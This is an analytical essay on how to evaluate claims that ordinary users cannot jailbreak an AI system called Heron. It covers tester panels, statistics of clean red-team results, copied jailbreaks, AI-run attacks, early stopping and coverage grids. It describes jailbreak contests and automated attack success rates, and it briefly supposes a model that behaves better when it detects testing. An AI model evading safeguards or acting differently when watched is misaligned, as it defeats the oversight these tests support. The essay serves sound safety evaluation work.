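To pass, a package must keep out at least 85% of the children before the demonstration and at least 80% over the full ten minutes. For unit packaging, such as blister packs, only the 80% threshold applies. A child's test normally counts as a failure if the child opens the package or gets at the contents. With unit packaging, the child has to reach more than eight units, or the number that could seriously harm a 25-pound child if that is lower. This definition of failure depends partly on harm, as a definition of a break based on uplift would.

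Testers don't always need the maximum of 200 children. They add groups of 50 until the running total of opened packages falls into a pass or fail range:

| Children so far | Pass, first 5 min | Continue | Fail | Pass, full 10 min | Continue | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0–3 | 4–10 | 11 or more | 0–5 | 6–14 | 15 or more |
| 100 | 4–10 | 11–18 | 19 or more | 6–15 | 16–24 | 25 or more |
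| 150 | 11–18 | 19–25 | 26 or more | 16–25 | 26–34 | 35 or more |
| 200 | 19–30 | – | 31 or more | 26–40 | – | 41 or more |

A package must do better to pass early than to pass late. With 50 children, at most three (6%) may open it in the first five minutes. With 200 children, the limit is 30 (15%). A package that 30 of 200 children open passes even though its true rate could easily be somewhat higher than 15%, so the law doesn't require the kind of statistical confidence that the claim about Heron does.

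A second panel tests whether adults can use the package. It consists of 100 people aged 50 to 70, 70% of them women, who get only the printed instructions a customer would get. Each has five minutes to open and close one package and then a minute to open and close an identical one. At least 90% must open the first package in time and also open and close the second in time. Those who can't open the first then try two packages without child-resistant caps. If they can't open and close both of those, the testers replace them.

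The choice of adults affects which caps pass. The panel consisted of people aged 18 to 45 until the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) replaced them with the older group. A cap that was too stiff for many 65-year-olds could have passed the old test. AI developers face a similar choice when they measure over-refusal, because a filter may rarely block the average customer but often block nurses or security researchers. The screening with ordinary packages is also worth copying. A useless answer to a harmless user should count against Heron's safeguards only if Heron would have answered properly without them.

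The regulation defines "cannot open it" precisely but leniently, allowing up to one child in five to get in. For Heron the limit is 1 in 500, which is a hundred times stricter. The leniency makes some sense for a medicine bottle, because the cap mainly delays the child until an adult notices, and a child who opens one bottle hasn't opened anybody else's. Neither reason applies to a model that gives out instructions for chemical weapons.

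The panel design applies better to AI models. The regulation selects children by age without screening for skill with caps, so a child who is unusually good at opening them counts like any other. The Commission's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs* describe the packages as significantly difficult for children under five to open, and the panel comes from the upper part of that age range. If most four-year-olds fail, two-year-olds presumably will too. A developer could likewise recruit from its more capable ordinary users, such as people who use chatbots every day at work.

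Motivation is harder to reproduce. A nursery-school child who tries to open a bottle because an adult asked probably represents a curious child at home fairly well, but a volunteer paid a flat fee to ask Heron about chemical weapons is a poor stand-in for someone who wants the answer. Anthropic's offer of up to $15,000 for a jailbreak partly corrected this, but a large prize also attracts people with experience, who are not ordinary users under most definitions.

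### How much better are experts?

The most direct evidence would come from giving novices and experts the same system, forbidden questions and amount of time. The studies and contests below each cover part of that comparison.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) is an early source of data on non-experts. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, hired 324 American crowdworkers to try to make an AI assistant behave badly in conversation, and collected 38,961 attacks. The workers chose their own topics and didn't know which of several models they were attacking. At each turn they saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one, which gave them two chances each time to get a harmful answer.

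About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, or around 620 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. Since workers could finish at least ten conversations an hour, the most active ones may have spent as many as 60 hours on the task, while the others averaged less than three. Heron's attacker, who had a limit of three hours, resembles the second group. Most of the data came from people who began as ordinary crowdworkers but ended with more practice at attacking language models than almost anyone else in 2022.

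These figures count attempts, so they don't show that the same 50 people were responsible for 80% of the breaks. But a red team can clearly include hundreds of ordinary people and still get most of its testing from a few dozen practised ones. The crowd was also not very representative. Of the 115 workers who answered a survey, none was aged 18 to 24, and about two thirds had a college degree, double the share in the US population.

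*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, by Li, Han and colleagues, measured how often experienced attackers succeed. Most of its red-teamers had tested at least three leading language models before release. They tried 240 harmful requests against four defences, all built on a small Llama 3 model. Each person had at most 30 minutes per request and could chat with the model over many turns. They broke the defences on 51.7% to 87.9% of the requests, and successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average.

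Those rates somewhat overstate what one attacker could achieve, because up to three people could try the same request in turn. The models also had no separate classifiers around them and are small and old by 2026 standards. Li and colleagues recruited no novices, so the study shows that experienced people could break these defences quickly, but not whether beginners could have done nearly as well.

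The same team found a limit to what skill with AI systems can achieve. They tried to remove dangerous knowledge of biology from a model, then had the red-teamers try to recover it. The red-teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and found 30 minutes too short, so Li and colleagues removed the time limit and ended the experiment after 240 hours of work in total. The red-teamers recovered the knowledge for 51.2% of 43 questions. Li and colleagues warn against comparing this figure with the others, since the setup and grading differed, but they suspect that attackers with a background in the subject would do better. This is a reason to treat subject expertise separately from skill with AI systems. For Heron, a chemist who has never jailbroken anything could be more dangerous than a skilled jailbreaker who only knows school chemistry.

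An account by a prizewinner at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, supports the same conclusion. Participants in one contest there had to show that a language model behaved worse than its published description implied. Writing for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the winner of the prize for best single submission credits the win mostly to understanding what the organisers wanted, and also to general knowledge of language models and a sense of which failures could hurt people. The winning entry showed that the model would invent legal documents on request, and the winner concluded that evaluators will need experts in subjects such as law. This is weak evidence, because it is one winner's explanation and the contest rewarded broad flaws more than single jailbreaks.

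Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that contestants in the company's first contest broke some models within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though clever contestants could usually break them within about a day. The community around the contests grew to about 15,000 people. Since then, developers have made their models much more robust, and the contests have moved from chatbots to agents, which act on a user's behalf and are harder to set up and attack. Fredrikson says that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack them. He also thinks that a student with no technical background could become "pretty competent" without years of experience. He has an interest in saying this because his company depends on recruiting such people, but the lawyer from Melbourne supports his claim.

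If Fredrikson is right, people with "no experience of attacking AI systems" are ordinary users only temporarily, because anyone who keeps trying to break models gains experience. A developer therefore can't rely on inexperience alone and has to limit time as well. The three hours allowed for Heron rule out the crowdworkers who put in dozens of hours, but real users face no such limit unless the developer suspends accounts that keep trying.

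The clearest sign that a few people account for most serious breaks is Anthropic's public demo, where four of 339 participants (1.2%) got past all eight questions. Anyone could enter, and the counts don't show whether those four had more skill, more patience or better luck. But if success is this concentrated, the most successful 1% of participants matter much more than the average one, and a small test panel can easily include none of them.

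### Copied jailbreaks and attacks run by AI

So far we have assumed that ordinary users work alone, but real ones can search the internet. A jailbreak is text or a way of phrasing a request, so a person with no skill can copy what took an expert weeks to find. For example, anyone who read the press coverage of the dispute over Fable could have copied the approach.

Smartcard evaluators rate finding an attack ("identification") separately from carrying it out ("exploitation"), as a presenter explained at CARDIS (2012), a smartcard research conference. By GlobalPlatform's current figures, an attack that took several experts more than four months to find scores 6 for time and 7 for expertise on identification. If a layman then carries it out in less than a day, it scores 3 for time and 0 for expertise on exploitation. Once the finder publishes the attack, only the exploitation scores apply to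 the next attacker.

In the general Common Criteria method, evaluators have to search public sources for known vulnerabilities, because published information can "substantially enhance the attack potential of a given attacker". The search goes out of date quickly, so the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) recommends repeating it if 30 days or more pass before the final report. This is good precedent for including published attacks in a definition of what an ordinary attacker can do. The packaging test does something similar, since the law requires four out of five children to fail even after they have watched someone demonstrate how to open the package.

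Copying doesn't always work, though, and known techniques backfired on some of the larger models that Maple and colleagues tested. A developer that runs its model as a service can also patch a jailbreak after it appears, which smartcard makers often can't do. The danger is greatest in the days between publication and patch, and for models that people have already downloaded. A universal jailbreak is far more useful to a copier than one that an expert tuned to a single question, because the copier may not know how to adapt the tuned one to other questions.

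If copying a jailbreak counts as breaking a system, whether ordinary users can break it depends on what experts publish. Once AISI's experts have broken a system, the claim that ordinary users cannot break it may be true only while AISI keeps its jailbreak private and nobody else finds it. A developer could object that this removes the difference between ordinary users and experts, and that red-teaming would then never end.

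The objection is partly right. When a jailbreak is public, easy to find and still working, ordinary users can paste it in as easily as experts can, and it would be misleading to call the system safe from them. But experts report many jailbreaks privately, and developers pay them to do so. Ordinary users can't copy a jailbreak that only its finder and the developer know about. The difference between ordinary users and experts therefore depends on secrecy and quick patching as well as on skill. A developer who leaves copying out of its definition of an ordinary user hides this from its customers.

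AI systems raise a similar problem because they can look for new jailbreaks as well as pass on old ones. Franco's automated attacks used one model to attack another and sometimes broke both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but he is a researcher who built the setup himself. The winner at DEF CON found automatic testing software a huge help, but only for people willing to learn it. An ordinary user could get the same benefit if someone published a one-click tool, or if an AI agent could install and run such software on request.

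Li and colleagues found that people broke far more requests than automated attacks did, even when a request counted as broken if any of six automated attacks succeeded. On the three defences tested with both, the automated attacks broke between 8.3% and 68.3% of requests, and people's success rate was between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points higher. That result is not reassuring now, because most of those attacks worked within a single turn, and the models that ran some of them were much weaker than the ones people can use in 2026.

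A developer can't test against tools that don't exist yet, but it can say which tools it allowed in testing. Under a related rule in Common Criteria, evaluators assessing a product built from parts that have already passed an evaluation don't have to reopen old vulnerabilities unless attacking them has become significantly easier, for instance because of new technology. For Heron, a much better attacking tool would be a reason to test again before the 90 days are up, as would a change to the classifiers. The $20 budget also needs to be reviewed, because it buys more automated attack attempts as AI gets cheaper.

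If AI assistance improves enough, the attacker's own skill could become nearly irrelevant. If anyone can tell an agent to spend three hours trying to break Heron, then requiring "no experience of attacking AI systems" no longer rules out any method of attack, and the definition of an ordinary user depends on time, money and access. Subject expertise might matter for longer, because the user still has to recognise a correct answer, although another model could help with that too.

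The definition should therefore include both copying and AI assistance, within limits that a tester can check. For Heron, the row for tools could read: "Web search, any jailbreak that was publicly available on 1 March, and any AI system open to the public on that date, within the $20." The developer should also separately measure and report the break rate for people who use none of these. A system that withstands unaided users but fails against copied jailbreaks needs faster patching and closer monitoring of public forums. If unaided users can break it, better safeguards should come first.

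## What does a test in which nobody breaks the model prove?

Suppose 300 people who fit the definition of an ordinary user each spend three hours trying to break Heron, and none succeeds. This result puts an upper limit on the share of ordinary users who could break Heron, but it doesn't show that none could. The limit depends mostly on how many people took part.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the true break rate, meaning the probability that an ordinary user breaks Heron within three hours. If the testers succeed or fail independently of one another, the probability that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high break rate would make a clean result very unlikely, so a clean result is evidence against high rates. By convention, statisticians reject every rate at which a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that survives satisfies

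(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three, which *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) calls very accurate for large *n*. Doctors use it too. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom claimed zero deaths or even zero complications in their series of operations.

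For 300 testers, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. To support the claim that fewer than 1 in 500 people who try to break Heron will succeed, the developer needs about 1,500 testers, all of whom must fail. At three hours each, that is roughly 4,500 hours of attacks, more than Anthropic's public demo attracted in a week.

The rule also helps reconcile Anthropic's two tests, which seemed to contradict each other. None of the 183 participants in the first test succeeded, which puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 1.6%. That is above the 1.2% who got past all eight questions in the later demo. If the true rate had been 1.2% in both tests, all 183 participants would still have failed about one time in nine.

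With an upper limit of 1% on the break rate, if a billion users each tried for three hours, up to ten million could succeed without contradicting the test of 300 people. If only one user in a thousand ever tried, up to 10,000 could succeed. The true number might be zero, but the test can't rule out numbers large enough to matter a great deal. At a break rate of one in a million, a thousand of the billion users could break the model, and a test with 300 people would still find no breaks 99.97% of the time. To lower the upper limit to one expected success among a billion users, the developer would need three billion testers.

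### How far a clean result should shift belief

The rule of three gives the rates that a clean result rules out. A developer may also want to know how much more confident to be that the model is safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, works this out by comparing two hypotheses. Under one, the model gives harmful answers at a dangerous rate *p*. Under the other, it does so at an acceptable rate *rp*, where *r* is usually one half. Dividing the probability of a clean result under the first hypothesis by its probability under the second gives the likelihood ratio:

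*ratio* = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]^*n*.

The new odds that the model is dangerous are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the test provided no evidence, and a ratio near 0 means it provided strong evidence of safety.

A clean result is weaker evidence of safety when the harm is rarer. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 harmful prompts. If the dangerous rate is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is half that, a dangerous model is 0.77 times as likely as an acceptable one to produce a clean result on AdvBench. Someone who began with a 50% belief that the model was dangerous should still think there is a 43% chance that it is. If the dangerous rate is 1 in 100 and the acceptable rate is again half that, the same result cuts the odds of danger about fourteenfold, which lowers the 50% to 7%.

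Kaur's term for the most that one result can shift belief, given a fixed testing budget, is the "evidential ceiling". It implies a rate below which no affordable benchmark can provide the evidence someone wants. If *N* is the largest feasible number of trials and *τ* the ratio that a clean result has to reach, that rate is approximately

*p*_min = −ln *τ* / [*N*(1 − *r*)].

With 100,000 trials, a clean result cannot even halve the odds if the dangerous rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm is rarer than this, because nobody has good estimates of the rates. The ceiling of 100,000 is an assumption, and a developer with automated attacks might be able to run many more. If the developer relies on human testers and can recruit at most 2,000, the boundary rises to about 1 in 1,440.

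The ratio that a test should reach depends on how bad it would be to release a dangerous model compared with delaying a safe one. In Kaur's example, a regulator thinks the release would be 100 times as bad as the delay, and starts with even odds that the model is dangerous. This regulator should require a ratio of 0.01. That takes 915 clean trials if the dangerous rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

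Kaur also tabulates how often a model with a given rate of harmful answers would pass by luck, which the preprint calls false certification. The figures are (1 − *p*)^*n* for different numbers of trials:

| True rate | 250 trials | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | <0.1% |
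| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The eight test suites that Kaur reviewed contain between 250 and 2,100 items. Most are large enough to detect harms that appear in 1% of answers, but all are far too small to detect harms that appear in one answer in 10,000. Kaur assumed these rates rather than measuring them on the suites, and two of the suites don't test for harmful answers in the ordinary way. The table therefore shows what tests of these sizes could detect, regardless of their content.

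Showing that a fix worked takes more prompts than getting a useful clean result. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each version, far more than any of the eight suites contains.

Kaur finds that with 520 prompts and a dangerous rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a model with a 1% rate should give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts. Seeing only one is therefore also evidence that the model is the safer kind, though weaker evidence than seeing none. As Kaur recognises, a clean result of any size does almost nothing to settle whether anyone *could* break the model, while one break that testers can reproduce is enough to show that someone could.

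### What counts as one trial

All of these formulas require *n* to be a count of independent trials. Messages from the same tester are not independent, because people adapt each message to the last answer. If each of Heron's 300 testers sends 200 messages, dividing 3 by the total of 60,000 gives a limit of 1 in 20,000, which is wrong even as a rate per message. It also doesn't measure how many people can break Heron.

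Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the previous reply. A second trial means starting again with another operator who knows nothing of the first attempt. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting each prompt as a separate trial.

Published results often leave unclear whether a failure rate applies to prompts or to answers. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts had drawn an answer worse than a reference refusal. If prompts are the unit, this puts the failure rate between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the testers sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card did not give the number of harmful answers. Users receive answers, so the rate per answer is more relevant, and nobody can calculate it from the card.

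Trials can also overlap without being parts of one campaign. Benchmark writers often produce prompts in families from a template, and a model that refuses one member of a family will probably refuse the rest. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

*design effect* = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the average size of a family and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective number. With families of 25 and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4.

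Testers can also be too alike. If Heron's 300 testers come in groups of 25 from the same offices and share the same ideas about how to trick a chatbot, the test may be only as informative as one with about 88 independent testers, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 3.4%. The packaging regulation guards against this by allowing no more than 20% of the children to come from any one site. Kaur cautions that putting this effective number of testers into such formulas is only a rough correction, and recommends a statistical model of the clustering for the final figure.

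Campaigns are expensive, but one good campaign, even counted as a single trial, can provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts. Its value depends on how much more often the red team breaks dangerous models than acceptable ones. If the team would break 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones, its failure to break a model is one ninth as likely when the model is dangerous as when it is acceptable, a ratio of (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1). With a dangerous rate of 1 in 1,000, a tester would need about 4,400 fixed prompts to match that ratio. A red team that breaks 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones is much less useful. Five campaigns in which it fails to break the model provide less evidence than one such campaign by the first team.

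Kaur made up these percentages to illustrate the formula. To measure the first, a developer needs a positive control, a model that it knows to be breakable and gives to the red team under the same conditions. If the red team also fails to break the control, its failure against the real model is weak evidence that the model is robust. Anthropic's test with 10,000 generated jailbreaks included a similar check, in which 86% of the jailbreaks worked with the classifiers off.

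The control for Heron could be an older version with a known weakness, mixed in so that the testers don't know which version they have. If that weakness is obvious, finding it shows only that the testers can find obvious weaknesses. If the real model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, success against the control will make the red team seem more discerning than it is. The second percentage is even harder to measure because it requires a model already known to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using a cautious upper bound when no good estimate exists.

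Kaur's calculations also assume that the test resembles real use, but the preprint's comparison of benchmark prompts with real ones gives reason to doubt this.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers ran into the limits of testing long before chatbots. An often quoted requirement for civil airliners allows fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of about ten billion hours before its first failure. That is 1.14 million years for a single copy, or 114 years for 10,000 copies running side by side. Even then the testers would have seen only one failure, too few for a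 reliable estimate.

Butler and Finelli also considered finding bugs, removing them, and extrapolating from the falling failure rate, a shortcut that resembles the red-teaming loop. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% within the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once the testers had removed 23 bugs. But later bugs appear so rarely that waiting for the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

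Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion from a different direction. They asked what someone with no prior opinion should expect from a system that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. If the failure rate is constant, the probability that it lasts a further time *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that the next 1,000 hours will also pass without one. An even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires having already observed a billion failure-free hours.

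By this formula, after five days without a break, the system in Anthropic's public demo had a 71% chance of surviving the remaining two. It was broken during those two days, which is only mildly surprising at those odds. The formula was probably too generous, because participants, unlike a flight computer's inputs, got better at causing failures. They worked through the questions in order and learned as they went, so the chance of a break was rising.

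AI developers, however, are better placed to test quickly. Butler and Finelli found that testing can work when testers can feed in inputs much faster than the system receives them in use. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers can't go much faster. A developer can run many copies of a chatbot at once and attack them automatically. But the users of a popular chatbot can send inputs faster than almost any test, and nobody can speed up a human tester who needs three hours.

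In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini noted that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible since their first paper. They argue that as the statistical limit becomes less restrictive, other doubts matter more, such as whether the part of the test that decides if an output is correct can be trusted. For a red team, that part is the grader. A million automated attacks with no reported breaks would put the upper limit on the break rate at 3 in a million, but only if the grader misses nothing. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. How much anyone can claim depends on the system and the other evidence available.

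### Prior knowledge and richer measurements

A developer does not start from complete ignorance. It knows how it trained the model and how earlier models fared, and may reasonably expect a low break rate before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in principle, but in their example the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior belief. Someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand hours, essentially has to believe the system is that reliable before testing it.

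A good track record rarely justifies such a belief. If a method has succeeded on all *n* previous products, and the developer knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that it succeeds on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After four secure models in a row, the probability that the fifth is secure would be 5/6. This assumes that the new model resembles the earlier ones and that the developer knows those were secure.

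The more promising reply is to record more than whether each attack succeeded. A model might answer one prompt once in 50 tries and another once in a million. A tester who tries each prompt once may see two refusals, and a pass-or-fail test would then score the prompts the same. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. It then uses the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probability among many more prompts.

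They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads out the very small values. For many kinds of data, the share of prompts above a given score shrinks exponentially towards the top of the range, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line:

ln(share of prompts scoring above *s*) ≈ *as* + *b*.

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. With 1,000 prompts, they can observe the score of the riskiest prompt in a thousand and use the line to predict the score of the riskiest in 100,000.

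To check the forecasts, they had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, and tested Claude models on them. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the probability for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but some misses were so large that the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Forecasts from larger tests were better.

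In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence. This takes little compute, but producing that sentence is not the same as giving useful instructions. They also ran a smaller, more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

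They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous. If each of 500,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer, at least one harmful answer is more than 99% likely. A developer who looked only for prompts that reliably break the model would miss this risk.

The method's main weakness for the claim about Heron is that the prompts in the test and in the forecast came from the same source. Real attackers change their approach when one fails, and new techniques spread. Jones and colleagues say they did not study such shifts and that their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale. Going from 300 testers to a billion users is a more than three-millionfold increase. The method also needs some measurable risk to extrapolate from. If every sampled answer is a refusal, testers can't fit a line without the model's internal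 probabilities, which a developer may be able to read but outside testers usually can't.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate small probabilities of harmful answers from fewer samples. The researchers alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, sample from that version, and then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. They report estimating probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from just 500 samples. By the rule of three, 500 harmless answers from the original model would establish only that the probability is below 0.6%, which is 60 times as high as 1 in 10,000. But each estimate applies only to a prompt that the tester already has, so the method can't measure the risk from a jailbreak that nobody has thought of.

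### Ending a test early

Since these tests are expensive, evaluators want to stop as soon as they have learned enough. The UK's AISI has published a tool for this called optstop, described in *Optimal stopping*. The tool tracks a credible interval, the range in which the success rate probably lies given the results so far. It ends sampling when that interval is narrow enough or has stopped changing. Otherwise, the test runs to its planned end.

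*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested optstop on evaluations with 200 tasks, each repeated ten times. In nine settings, optstop saved between 57% and 97% of the planned trials and led to the same overall conclusions as the full runs. It would save less on a test planned with few trials. The evaluations were public benchmarks of skills such as mathematics and writing, where it matters little whether the true score is 70% or 71%.

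AISI warns that stopping a test is most dangerous when a model succeeds only rarely, because "a single rare success can be the whole point of the test". In red-teaming, that success is a break. After 300 trials without a break, the interval for the break rate runs from zero to about 1%. It looks narrow, and a few more trials will hardly change it, but among a billion users it covers anything from no breaks to ten million. Optstop therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. This is sensible, but a developer who wants to support a claim of 1 in 500 must still set the required precision to suit that claim.

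Deciding to extend a test after seeing a break also makes the test easier to pass. Suppose Heron's developer plans to test 1,497 people and pass the model if nobody breaks it, but one person does. The developer points out, correctly, that one break among 2,371 people would also have supported a limit of 1 in 500. It leaves Heron unchanged and recruits 874 more testers, none of whom breaks the model. Either plan alone would pass a model with a true rate of 1 in 500 no more than 5% of the time. Starting with the first plan and switching to the second after a break gives that model two chances to pass, and it passes 7.6% of the time. To keep the risk at 5%, the developer has to fix the rule for continuing before testing starts, as the packaging regulation does, and make the stages large enough to offset the second chance.

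## How is the coverage of a red team assessed?

The upper limit that a developer draws from a clean result assumes that testers attack Heron the way its users would. If the testers were a random sample of those users and behaved as they normally do, they would try the same attacks about as often, and the developer wouldn't need to check which ones they tried. Real red teams aren't such a sample. If all 1,500 of Heron's testers write in English and frame their requests as fiction, their failure to break Heron is little evidence about whether requests in Vietnamese or in photographs of handwriting would also fail.

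Coverage is how much of the space of possible attacks and harms a red team has tested. Nobody can list that whole space, so developers measure coverage indirectly, using a grid of cases, the variety of the prompts, and the rate at which new failures turn up.

### Grids of harms and techniques

The developer makes a grid with harms down the side and techniques, languages and media (text, images, sound) along the top, then marks each combination that someone has tried. The empty cells show where to test next.

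Heron's claim covers twenty forbidden questions, so a grid that crosses them with fifteen techniques, ten languages and three media has 9,000 cells. Putting an upper bound of 1% on the success rate in every cell would take about 300 attempts per cell without a success, or 2.7 million in all. In practice, testers tend to mark a cell as covered after far fewer attempts.

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system from Microsoft Research in which one model writes attacks, a second answers them and a third judges the answers. The system uses the results to choose what to try next. Its grid crosses twelve risks, such as jailbreaks and invented facts, with nine capabilities, such as reasoning and using tools safely. In a run of 99 attacks on one chatbot, the first twelve tested each risk once and produced no failures. The thirteenth produced a failure in a category that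 had just passed, so testing each risk only once would have missed it.

CART then aimed 58 of its remaining 87 attacks at the two weakest categories. This is a sensible way to find failures, but it left only 39 attacks in the whole run for the other ten categories, which make up 90 cells of the grid. Since each attack has one main cell, at least 51 of those cells were not the main cell of any attack.

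Coverage also depends on what counts as "covered". *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates new attacks from old ones. On a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, the system found 47 flaws across all six of the paper's categories, while three human experts with the same number of queries found 12 flaws in five categories. Wei and colleagues count a category as covered only if an attack in it succeeds. This is reasonable for comparing attack methods on a weak model, but not for measuring coverage near the end of the red-teaming loop, because a model that nobody could break would score zero out of six however hard the testers tried. A developer deciding whether to stop has to count serious attempts, including the failed ones.

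A grid also contains only what its designers thought of. For example, a full grid of offensive topics could have left out the use of conversational context that fooled Dinan and colleagues' classifier.

### Varied wording and real users' prompts

Developers usually measure variety by converting each prompt into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists, and calculating how alike the prompts are on average. This helps because automated attackers often find one prompt that works and then produce many near-copies of it. CART's attacking model gets short descriptions of the 12 most recent attacks and the five that scored highest for risk, and has to change something such as the language, format or persona. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an old pattern can return once the model no longer gets its description.

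Wei and colleagues tested what happens when their system no longer has to vary its prompts, or no longer has to cover every category:

| Version of the system | Flaws found | Diversity of prompts | Categories with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 47 | 0.81 | 6 of 6 |
| No diversity requirement | 39 | 0.42 | 4 of 6 |
| No category requirement | 44 | 0.78 | 2 of 6 |

Without the category requirement, the system found nearly as many flaws with nearly as varied prompts, but all the flaws were in two categories. Someone who checked only the number of flaws and the diversity score would have noticed almost nothing wrong.

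Similarity of wording is also a poor guide to whether two attacks are different. Fable responded very differently to requests to review code and requests to fix it, but the two could be almost identical as text, so a rule against near-copies might have thrown out the one that worked. Conversely, two stories with different characters and settings can rely on the same trick.

The same technique can compare test prompts with what people really ask. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar set of harmful prompts, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. On average, the benchmark prompts were less than a third as similar to the real queries as they were to each other. The scores were 0.057 and 0.18 by a method based on shared words, and 0.055 and 0.19 by one based on a neural network.

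Kaur points out that, without some assumption linking a benchmark's prompts to the prompts users send, finding no failures on the benchmark puts no limit on the rate of harm in real use. The failures could all come from kinds of prompts that the benchmark hardly covers but users send constantly.

The measured gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Most people use chatbots for help with things like essays or code, so we would expect their queries to differ from a list of harmful requests. For Heron, it matters whether the test prompts resemble real attacks, and Kaur says explicitly that the comparison doesn't address this. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. A developer could use the attacks in its own logs, but its monitoring will mostly have caught the kinds the developer already knew to look for.

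### When new failures stop appearing

Suppose Heron's testers find 20 new kinds of failure in the first week, six in the second and one in the third. This decline could mean that few are left, but it would also occur if the testers were running out of ideas.

Wei and colleagues plotted the flaws found over 20 hours by their system and by simpler methods. The simpler methods found flaws early and then levelled off, while their system kept finding more in the same model. A developer using only the simpler methods might have stopped when the curve flattened, with many flaws still undiscovered. A flat curve is therefore evidence only that one way of attacking has stopped finding new flaws, and the developer should check whether a different team can find more.

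Zhang and colleagues instead plotted the share of all attacks so far that had succeeded. GPT-5.5 wrote attacks against Kimi K2.6, and seven models each judged a separate run. The average success rate was 57.73% after 225 attacks and 57.83% after 285, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the estimate had settled.

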